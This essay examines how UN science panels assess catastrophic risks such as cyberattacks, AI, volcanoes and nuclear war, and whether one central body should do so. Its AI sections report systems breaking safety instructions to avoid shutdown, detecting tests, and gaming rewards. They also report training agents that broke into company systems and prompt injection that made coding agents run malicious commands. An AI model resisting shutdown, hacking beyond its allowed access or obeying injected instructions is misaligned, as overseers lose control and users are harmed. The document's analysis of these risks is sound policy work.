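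The deadlock was partly over a contested seat. Czechia, Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Russia had put forward candidates for Eastern Europe's places on the bureau. Allan and colleagues report that Russia opposed any procedure that might let the plenary vote down its nominee. Delegates also spent time on whether a head of state should sign their credentials. They did not get to the detailed rules for the expert committee, on which the panel's scientific independence will largely depend. One observer thought the first assessments might appear in 2030, but called that date very ambitious.

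The chair tried again with an informal meeting in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026. It was attended by 145 people from ninety member countries and the EU. The secretariat published the resulting documents on 11 November and, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*, will explain them online on 14 December. The plenary must then resume its first session and finish the rules before the panel can scan for new dangers.

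## Misuse of digital technology and artificial intelligence: what a UN panel can assess

Even a slow panel can give a useful answer about a chemical, because the chemical's properties don't change. Its findings on digital technology may be out of date before it publishes them. Attackers may use a software flaw that nobody knew about a month earlier, and a new AI model may do things its predecessor could not. Access is also harder. Toxicologists can buy carbon nanotubes and test them, but outside researchers have no equivalent access to a state's cyber weapons or a company's unreleased model. Lopez-Claros and colleagues wanted their technology office to cover both digital technology and AI, which are a harder test than chemicals of the claim that science can find a danger in time.

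### How a cyberattack could become a catastrophe

Most attacks on computers are theft, fraud or spying, and their victims mainly lose money or secrets. Attacks on critical infrastructure, the services such as electricity, water, banking and communications that everything else depends on, could do much greater harm. In the final report of their talks on the subject, published as the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), governments warn that such attacks could have "cascading national, regional and global effects". They mention undersea cables, satellite networks and industrial control systems, which are the computers that run machinery such as turbines and pumps.

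If attackers shut down the electricity supply of a large region, mobile phone masts switch to batteries, many of which last only a few hours. Card payments stop working when communications fail. Petrol stations cannot pump the fuel that hospitals soon need for their generators. Engineers then have to restart the grid without the phones they normally use to coordinate. If the attackers only switched equipment off, power may return within hours or days. If they destroyed large transformers, restoring power could take much longer, because few factories make them and a replacement can take more than a year.

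Past cyberattacks have fallen well short of a global catastrophe. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it by hand within hours. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. One of the widest failures was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, but most services were back within days.

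In 2015, Lloyd's, the insurance market, and the University of Cambridge modelled a deliberately extreme cyberattack scenario in which attackers damage 50 generators and leave 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power, costing between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. People would die, but far fewer than 800 million, the usual threshold for a global catastrophic risk. An attack could kill that many only by stopping power and food distribution on several continents for months, or by starting a war between nuclear-armed states. War seems more plausible, since a government that loses its communications in a crisis may assume a nuclear strike is coming.

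### What states have agreed about conduct online

Governments have discussed these dangers at the UN for more than twenty years, first in six small groups of experts and then in two working groups open to every member state. When the second working group finished in July 2025, its participants reaffirmed 11 norms of responsible behaviour and agreed again that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do online. Under the norms, for example, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online, and it should respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure.

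The norms are voluntary and leave states considerable discretion. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure applies only when a state's activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it adds little to what the law already forbids. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical. After twenty years of talks, governments still disagree about whether new binding obligations are needed or whether implementing the existing framework is enough.

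The delegations themselves assessed the threats. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the part of the agenda on threats as the basis for how states understand and rank the dangers. The resulting list is sensible and includes ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), the growing market in hacking tools, and AI models that make attacks easier for people with little skill. But the final report does not estimate how likely any of these threats is, or identify which of them could cause the cascade it warns about.

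A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working groups. According to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*, it belongs to the General Assembly and reports to the committee that deals with disarmament and international security. Its first substantive session took place from 20 to 24 July 2026. States may use it to discuss threats, explain how the norms apply to particular kinds of attack, develop further norms, build up a directory of officials to contact in a crisis, and help poorer countries improve their defences. States take all decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, so a single government can block any of them. The Mechanism cannot investigate an attack or punish the state behind it.

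The UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security has no scientific arm. The closest equivalent is its two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their capacity. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. Outside experts may brief the groups, but governments disagree about whether this should be routine. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that 92 outside organisations applied to take part in the first round and that governments blocked 50 of them. Any one government could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the blocked organisations respond to cyberattacks or run networks, so they hold much of the evidence that a scientific assessment would need.

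### How the UN created its AI Panel

For AI, the UN set up a body of experts in which no government has a seat. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023, recommended an international scientific panel in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). The Advisory Body also considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It decided that the world did not need one yet, but that governments might have to consider it if the risks became more serious. Later that month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create the panel.

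Agreeing on its terms took another eleven months. The Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they produce one summary report, along with shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects they choose. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others, where the members present their report.

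More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, Guterres proposed a list of 40, and the Assembly voted on it in February 2026. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine objected to the inclusion of a Russian expert on AI regulation. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission objected to the whole project, calling the Panel a "significant overreach" and saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

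The resolution calls for assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may tell governments the likely effects of different policies but not which policy to choose. It synthesises existing research, has no mandate to run its own experiments, and must leave out military uses of AI. Its future is uncertain because the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms during a review of the Global Digital Compact at the session that begins in September 2027.

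The military limit matters most for catastrophic risk. The Panel can study how criminals might use AI to attack a power grid, but not how soldiers might. The Global Mechanism can discuss military attacks but has no scientists. Egriselda López chairs the Mechanism and co-chairs the Global Dialogue, which may help the two communities talk, but still leaves nobody with the job of assessing AI-assisted attacks by states.

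### What the Panel reported in July 2026

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI capabilities.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites plenty of evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel also cites measurements of AI agents, systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Researchers time how long a skilled person takes to do a software task, then check whether an agent can complete it. The length of the tasks the best agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

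The Panel found no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not predict good behaviour later. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, for which independent testing is normal.

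Control of the technology is highly concentrated. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosted 15 per cent. Most other governments therefore depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

The Panel's material on hacking adds much to what the diplomats wrote about AI in 2025. In the spring of 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used such models to search its Firefox browser and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before. An attacker with the same model could look for the same flaws. People can also turn AI agents against their owners. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents that coding agents read, and up to 84 per cent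 of their attempts made the agents run malicious commands.

The report is much less certain about AI-assisted biological weapons, the danger most likely to reach the catastrophic threshold. Studies indicate that AI is reducing the expertise needed to make these weapons, but the Panel could not say how large the risk is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. This leaves a government with little to go on when deciding whether to restrict AI models that do this.

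Perhaps a fifth of the report is relevant to catastrophe. The rest covers other proper subjects for a UN panel, including jobs, farming, schools, deepfakes, children's safety and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. The evidence on some of these is also very uncertain. In the occupations most exposed to AI, for example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.

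When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its report, its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, went further than the detailed findings. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This claim is true but weak, since science can offer few such guarantees about any powerful technology. The evidence of deception and rule-breaking in tests is a better reason for concern, because it shows a specific way in which control might fail.

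The ban on prescribing policy has proved fairly loose. The Panel wrote that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems, and that liability rules must take account of who actually controls an agent. It also called a permanent UN forum for governments and AI developers a "promising option". A strict reader could count all three statements as recommendations. But no government has to follow them, so in practice the rule mostly affects the Panel's tone.

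### The September brief on loss of control

The Panel's first thematic brief examines one case. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in training and testing at OpenAI broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel published its assessment on 21 September, two days before a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

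The brief defines loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He says all three have now occurred together in a real system. This is partly because developers train agents by rewarding them for good results. An agent may learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, or to interfere with the scoring.

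The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but added that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones. The summary page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes the methods it reviewed from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers.

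Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute the whole approach. Virginia Dignum served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. They argue that the builders set the agents up to act as they did by giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. In their view, the Panel should have treated the case as a company's failure and looked first to liability law, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it. They also object to the Panel reading the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed motives. The brief includes a disclaimer about such language, but then describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group.

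The objection to the language is fair. The larger objection is less convincing, because a careless company and a faulty training method can both contribute to an incident, and the Panel mentions both. Liability also works worst for the largest losses. The Panel points out that some could be too large for any single firm to cover, and no court could make a company pay for a global catastrophe afterwards. Still, the dispute shows how much influence a body without powers can have. The Panel affected which remedies governments would consider first by choosing this incident for its first brief and explaining it mainly as a training problem.

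### How the International AI Safety Report compares

Governments organised a scientific assessment of AI before the UN did. They commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and it became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs this project as well. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, together with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominate an advisory group. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, and a second full report in February 2026.

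The Bletchley governments had a usable document six months after asking for it. The UN took 21 months between the Global Digital Compact and a preliminary report, and the first full report is due in 2027. Diplomacy accounted for nearly all of the difference. The Panel's members finished their report less than four months after meeting, and they issued the September brief about two months after the incident ended. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the Panel's findings do not need government approval, which also saves a great deal of time.

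The two bodies differ more in scope. The International AI Safety Report focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and on how developers and governments can reduce those risks. It is therefore closer to what a body for catastrophic risks would need. The UN Panel covers benefits as well as risks and gives much more attention to poorer countries. Neither recommends particular policies. The Panel relies on the earlier Safety Report for several of its main points, including the lack of independent safety testing.

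The UN mainly adds legitimacy. When about 30 countries have helped to organise an assessment, the rest can easily dismiss it as someone else's, and the Panel notes that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The Panel's own members come from every region and were appointed by a vote of the Assembly. This does little for the quality of the science, but it could matter a good deal if governments ever negotiate rules.

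The earlier project also provides some evidence that science can give early warning. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that, at a session on the report on 20 February 2026, Bengio singled out the rapid rise of agents that work for long periods with access to the internet and to passwords. The incident at OpenAI, which involved this kind of system, began about three months later. The warning therefore came in time, but nobody had a duty to act on it.

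### The evidence dilemma

Both projects describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding whether to restrict a technology. If governments act early, on weak evidence, they may ban something useful or guard against the wrong danger. If they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened, or companies may have built the technology into so much of the economy that removing it is impractical.

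Regulators faced a mild version of this problem with carbon nanotubes and managed reasonably well, because they had years to act and a low exposure limit cost little. They have much less time with AI. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about threefold between one annual report and the next, and if it doubles every four months, eightfold. At these rates, it would grow 8-fold to 38-fold between August 2025, when the Assembly set up the Panel, and May 2027, when the Panel should present its first full report. Any finding about what agents cannot do is likely to be wrong by the time governments discuss it.

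The argument from this dilemma, that "by the time we have proof it will be too late", is strong only when the harm is hard to reverse and there is some evidence of the mechanism, even if nobody has seen the full effect. Without those conditions, it could justify restricting almost any new technology, and in 1986 it would have justified laws against grey goo. Loss of control over AI arguably meets both conditions, since a capable system might resist correction and researchers have observed agents breaking rules. Job losses do not meet the first condition in the same way, because governments can still help affected workers after measuring the effect.

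The International AI Safety Report also describes two of the options between acting and waiting. Governments or companies can decide in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards, so that they don't have to debate the response from scratch when the evidence arrives. Or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which shifts the burden of uncertainty from the public to the developer. The UN Panel mostly suggests ways to get evidence sooner, through harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". All of its suggestions require someone outside the company to have access to more information than outsiders have now.

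### Who can demand information

Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel no right to any information. Its members read published research and may consult outside experts informally. For the September brief, they used what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, together with an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. When the Panel's July report described AI systems violating safety instructions in laboratory settings, the more serious incident at OpenAI had been under way since May. Nobody was obliged to tell the Panel about it, and the Panel could not have known what to ask.

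Two international inspectorates have much greater powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and open their facilities to the agency. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If enough material for one bomb goes missing, they aim to notice in time for other countries to respond. The agency sets this amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

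This system failed in Iraq, where the government ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice, including to places a government has not declared as nuclear sites. The protocol applies only in countries that have accepted it.

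The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has similar rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Member states declare factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit them. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspected country may not refuse, although it can shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Through its routine work, the organisation confirmed in July 2023 that the last chemical weapons its members had declared were destroyed.

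Even these powers only allow inspectors to gather and report information. North Korea refused an IAEA request for a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced the next year that it was leaving the treaty. Other governments failed to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the inspectors had raised the alarm.

An AI inspectorate would have some advantages over the nuclear one. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and they need big data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so inspectors would have relatively few places to visit. The large disadvantage is that a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, so inspectors could not keep track of it by weighing it, as they can with plutonium. They would also have to know what to look for inside the model, and the Panel calls checking that an AI system works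 as intended an open problem.

The comparison is also limited in a more basic way, because IAEA inspectors check compliance with a treaty that defines the forbidden act, while a science body looking for new dangers needs information before anyone has written a rule. The reporting of accidents and near misses is a closer model. Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes must investigate and should send out a preliminary report within 30 days. The investigators try to prevent another crash and do not assign blame. Airlines and manufacturers everywhere can then correct a fault that only one of them has experienced.

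In 2026 the Panel repeatedly pointed governments towards something similar for AI. Its July report listed expanding incident databases as one possible response to weak testing, and its September brief noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said at the brief's launch that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems partly through incident reporting, but that the same practices might not be enough for more capable agents. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep public databases of AI incidents. European law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but there is no worldwide duty to do so.

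Governments agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing in public until radiation had set off alarms in Sweden two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them across a border. The convention doesn't restrict reactors and requires little more than prompt information, which is probably why states could agree on it so quickly. A similar treaty for AI would give the Panel's successors much better information. However, developers still couldn't report what they had failed to notice, which could be a lot if AI systems get better at hiding what they do.

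## One body for all dangers or a separate panel for each

The 2020 proposal would have a single office watch every technology, from modified microbes to software. The UN has instead been creating separate panels, such as those on chemicals and AI. In September 2024, governments asked WHO and three other agencies to set up an independent panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. In December 2024, the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, which the UN had not examined in full since the late 1980s. That panel should report in 2027.

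Four good panels could still leave other dangers uncovered, and nobody would be responsible for noticing them. But a single body covering every danger might not know enough about any of them. The choice depends partly on where the gaps in coverage are.

### A map of the gaps

The most thorough search for gaps is by Rhodes and Kemp (2019). They covered eight hazards, taken mostly from an earlier report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies such risks. They mapped treaties and official bodies, and also networks of experts outside government, because these networks do nearly all the work on some hazards. They also examined inequality and ecological collapse, which make societies more vulnerable.

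| Danger | What Rhodes and Kemp found in place | What they found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Good detection and warning, joint work on deflection | Preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Observatories that share data | Any organisation in charge, standard alert levels |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, inspections | Plans for famine and other after-effects |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad coverage of human, animal and plant health | Checks on biological weapons, national capacity to contain outbreaks |
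| Climate change | Extensive science, several treaties | Plans for tipping points and extreme warming |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding 2010 decision under the biodiversity treaty, which the US has not joined | Binding rules on research or use |
| AI | Voluntary principles and safety work | International law on advanced AI, autonomous weapons or cyberwar |
| Unknown risks | Scattered national foresight exercises | A place to bring the results together |

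The AI row is now out of date, since the UN has a panel on the subject, though still no worldwide binding rules.

The row on volcanoes gives the best argument for a central body. Rhodes and Kemp cite an estimate of one super-eruption about every 17,000 years, against one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group of space agencies that plans deflection missions, while super-eruptions have little more than an association of observatories. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a space agency might push an asteroid off course and nobody can stop an eruption. But no one at the UN ever compared the two risks and decided that asteroids deserved more attention.

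The same study also contains evidence that specialists can manage a danger without a body overseeing all dangers. National space agencies and research institutes do most of the work on asteroids and report to a UN committee, and Rhodes and Kemp think this works well on the technical side. They also think the world has dealt effectively with ozone-destroying gases, which have their own treaty.

Rhodes and Kemp showed that there are many gaps and no central body, but they did not test whether the lack of a central body explains the gaps. It probably doesn't explain the gap on solar geoengineering. Switzerland proposed at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and again in 2024 that experts examine the subject, but withdrew the text both times because governments could not agree. They would have brought the same disagreement to a central body. A central body could make progress fairly easily on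 super-volcanoes, however, since hardly anyone objects to studying them.

### Dangers that combine and dangers nobody compares

A very large volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war could all fill the upper atmosphere with dust or soot, cool the planet and ruin harvests for years. Rhodes and Kemp point out that the world would have to prepare for much the same effects from all three. The new panel on nuclear war will study how a war would affect farming, but its mandate does not cover whether food reserves meant for a nuclear war would also help after an eruption.

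Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a worse combination in 2013. If governments were cooling the planet by having aircraft spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, a war or pandemic could stop the flights. The particles would fall out within a few years, and the warming they had been masking would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster. A panel on pandemics would have no reason to consider the effects of stopping these flights.

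Separate panels can work together on such problems but have been slow to do so. IPBES, the biodiversity panel, was founded in 2012 but did not hold its first joint workshop with the IPCC until December 2020, although climate change had been affecting wildlife throughout that time.

Cooperation between panels would also not produce the ranking that a government with limited money needs. The figures for natural hazards show how hard ranking would be. If a super-eruption killed 800 million people, one every 17,000 years would average about 47,000 deaths a year. An equally deadly asteroid impact every 500,000 years would average 1,600. Antimicrobial resistance directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019, far more than either average. But a society that can carry on under a steady toll might not recover from losing a tenth of its people at once. Nobody can calculate an average for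 engineered pandemics or AI, because there are no past catastrophes to count.

Any ranking would therefore rest heavily on judgement. National governments already make such judgements. Britain has published a national risk register since 2008 that scores very different emergencies for likelihood and impact. In 2024 Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND assessed six global hazards for the US government, as a 2022 law required, and found that the overall risk had been rising. A research team did this work without a new institution, which suggests that the UN could afford to do the same.

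### The case for keeping panels apart

The usual argument for separate panels is that expertise in one danger does not transfer to another. A toxicologist who knows why long fibres damage lungs has no special knowledge of whether an AI agent will obey instructions. The IPCC's last full assessment needed more than 700 authors for climate change alone. An office with a few dozen staff could not do work of that depth on ten subjects, and if it hired outside experts for each, it would in effect be running ten separate panels.

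Evidence also goes out of date at different speeds for different dangers. The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years, which is tolerable because most of its basic findings last much longer. The UN AI Panel reports every year and adds briefs in between. This is a weaker argument for separate panels than it looks, since one body could publish on several timetables.

Politics is a more serious problem. A dispute over one seat and the rules of procedure has held up the chemicals panel since February 2026. If the same plenary had also governed the work on AI and nuclear war, all of it would have stopped. A single body would also face the opponents of every panel it replaced. The United States voted against the appointment of the AI Panel, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel on nuclear war. Both panels went ahead anyway, but if one body had covered every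 danger, all four governments would have had a reason to oppose all of its work, including parts they didn't mind, such as asteroid warnings.

Many science bodies in today's UN work by consensus, so a body designed for the present has to survive a hostile member. The majority voting that Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose would stop any single state from blocking the office, though it depends on their reformed Assembly. But separate panels would not protect against a government that objects to the whole system. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave both the IPCC and IPBES, along with dozens of other international bodies.

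### What the UN has at its centre

The nearest thing to a general science body is the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which has already closed once. Ban Ki-moon set up the first version in 2013, with sustainable development as its main subject. António Guterres succeeded him in January 2017, and later that year his office confirmed that the 26-member board would disband (Research Professional News, *UN science board axed*, 2017). His spokesman said Guterres would explore a new panel that reflected his own priorities, but Guterres did not announce one until August 2023. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, its members would be seven outside scholars, the chief scientists of UN agencies, the UN's technology envoy and the head of the United Nations University.

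The Board's terms of reference (United Nations, 2025) come close to what a body for catastrophic risk would need, because one of its functions is to advise on scientific areas that the UN system does not cover. But it advises only the Secretary-General and his senior managers, and the Secretary-General also directs its choice of those areas. Members are unpaid, must keep discussions confidential and need to meet in person only once a year. The terms give them no channel for communicating with the General Assembly.

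The UN Scientific Advisory Board has done useful work within these limits. Its *Publications* page shows 11 short briefs between January 2025 and March 2026. About five deal with dangers that could plausibly become global catastrophes: synthetic biology, solar geoengineering, mirror life, deception by AI systems, and ways to verify what developers claim about advanced AI. Others cover subjects such as deep-sea mining and the biology of ageing. SSRC, an American social science organisation, carries a later list that adds Earth system tipping points, one of the gaps that Rhodes and Kemp had found in climate governance. The Board therefore picks up neglected dangers, but it does not state which of its subjects matters most.

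The Board may have tried this, but outsiders can't tell. It scans every year for new scientific opportunities and risks. In 2025 it presented the findings to the UN's senior managers and circulated the report internally, according to the Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). The programme, which supports the Board, has an approved budget of $2.14 million for the period ending in December 2027. Compagnia di San Paolo, an Italian foundation, contributed $1 million, and Quebec's research fund contributed $200,000. The programme's main challenges include finding sustainable funding and bringing the members together regularly.

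The Board's future also depends on the next Secretary-General, who could close it as easily as Guterres closed the last Board. At the start of December 2026 the Security Council still could not agree on a successor to Guterres (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). The successor takes office on 1 January 2027 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*).

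The UN has also tried to rank dangers by survey. For its first *Global Risk Report*, published in 2025, it asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, to score 28 risks for importance and for how well prepared international institutions were. Misinformation and disinformation ranked as the greatest vulnerability. The survey shows what worried these people in 2024, but it cannot show which risks are largest, because most respondents would have had no special knowledge of volcanoes or engineered viruses. Misinformation could make a pandemic much worse, but it is hard to see how it would kill a tenth of humanity by itself.

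A third piece of the centre, an emergency platform, was never created. Guterres proposed it in 2021 for shocks that hit several regions and parts of the economy at once. A policy brief of March 2023 explained that it would be a set of procedures agreed in advance, not a standing institution. Under these procedures, the Secretary-General could bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited time. The brief's examples of such shocks included a biological attack, a breakdown of the internet, a major event in outer space and an unforeseen event.

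Some governments feared that the platform would give the Secretary-General too much power to act without them. World leaders left it out of the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. They asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. The platform was a tool for responding to disasters, not for identifying dangers. Still, its omission is a bad sign for the 2020 proposal, which would require governments to accept binding law when they would not even agree in advance to emergency meetings.

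### How science reaches the General Assembly

A central body would need an audience for its advice, and two studies looked at whether the UN General Assembly could be that audience. *Strengthening Science Advisory Processes within the UN General Assembly* (Espey and Casarin, 2024) combines a literature review with four case studies from sub-Saharan Africa. It identifies four routes by which outside evidence reaches the Assembly directly: UN agencies write briefings, some countries consult their own scientists before a debate, the Assembly's president or the Secretary-General holds occasional events, and an officially recognised group for the scientific community speaks when invited. All four are more or less ad hoc. An informant in Espey's earlier research asked, "who is the chief science adviser to the UNGA?", but the Assembly doesn't have one.

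Schmidt, Al Otaibi and colleagues wrote *Strengthening Science Advice in the UN General Assembly* as master's students at University College London, working for the International Science Council. They screened about 3,000 publications, read 62 in full and interviewed 16 people: three diplomats, four UN staff, five people from scientific organisations and four academics.

The interviewees described UN agencies that often work in isolation and sometimes compete. Many countries' missions in New York have neither the time to read evidence nor the staff to interpret it, while rich countries bring science advisers. As one UN official put it, one nation, one vote does not mean "one nation, one scientific voice". The strongest practical argument for a single body is that a shared source of advice would help the smaller missions most, since a three-person mission would struggle to read long reports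 from ten separate panels.

Schmidt and colleagues recommended a permanent science advice body with its own secretariat, reporting directly to the Assembly. Interviewees from all four groups supported something like this, but several had doubts. One academic thought the UN was too large and decentralised for a single design. A UN official believed that evidence lasts in the Assembly only if member states bring it themselves. Someone from a scientific organisation wanted the new body to stay independent of the UN, and complained that ad hoc bodies such as the Scientific Advisory Board add to the lack of coordination. A diplomat called the Assembly one of the "least scientifically engaged" UN bodies and thought this was probably deliberate.

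These findings need some caution. The International Science Council commissioned the study and suggested more than 50 possible interviewees, and the study recommends a large role for the Council. The students made their own selection, but three diplomats are a small sample for 193 member states, and diplomats would have to use the advice. Neither study was about catastrophic risk. They show that the Assembly handles evidence badly in general, and a warning about a new technology would presumably meet the same obstacles.

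Espey and Casarin suggested lighter remedies that would not require a new body of experts. The Assembly's president could announce a few policy questions at the start of each session, so that scientists know what governments want answered. A yearly meeting with scientists could take place just before the leaders' debates, in the same building. A permanent "knowledge officer" would gather evidence from existing networks and explain it to diplomats.

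### A small office that scans and ranks

The two designs can be combined. A small office would look across all fields for new dangers, compare them and publish a ranking. Specialist panels would do the detailed assessments. If no panel fully covered a danger, the office would commission a study from a temporary group. The panel on nuclear war is a good model for such a group, with 21 members, one question and a deadline for its report.

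Such an office could have paid for a study of mirror bacteria years before 2024. For supervolcanoes, it could ask the existing observatories what a common alert system would cost. On AI, it would leave most of the work to the AI Panel, but it could ask that panel and WHO for a joint assessment of AI-assisted biological weapons, since each has expertise the other lacks.

The UN already has most of the parts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board scans for risks, and its 2025 work plan also listed support for international scientific panels (UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025). The UN still lacks a public ranking of risks, a duty to send that ranking to the Assembly, and some money for urgent studies. The office would also need the right to question the panels and get answers. That could be the hardest part, because member governments approve the programme of work in bodies such as the IPCC, and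 they may not welcome requests from an official in New York.

A published ranking would also draw opposition from any country whose main industry came near the top. That country would attack the method, and the office would have to admit that its scores for AI or engineered viruses were partly guesswork. The office could reduce the opposition by publishing ranges and the reasons behind them, and showing where its advisers disagreed. Even a disputed ranking would be better than the present situation, in which the attention a danger gets depends on which scientists happened to organise and which government sponsored a resolution.

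The UN's shortage of money favours the small office. The Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion the year before, and cut more than 2,000 posts. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the organisation faced financial collapse because members were not paying their dues. Cuts like these usually lead to calls to merge bodies that look similar, and science panels look similar to finance officials.

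Merging the panels would save very little. Most of the scientists are unpaid, so the costs are mainly secretariats, travel and translation. A UN official interviewed by Schmidt and colleagues put the cost of running the IPCC at about $8 million a year. Ten bodies of that size would cost as much as 2.3 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and governments fund the IPCC largely through voluntary contributions anyway. The greater danger is that governments will set up panels without the staff to run them. When they asked for the panel on antimicrobial resistance, they wanted it to use existing resources, which in a year of cuts can mean taking staff from other work.

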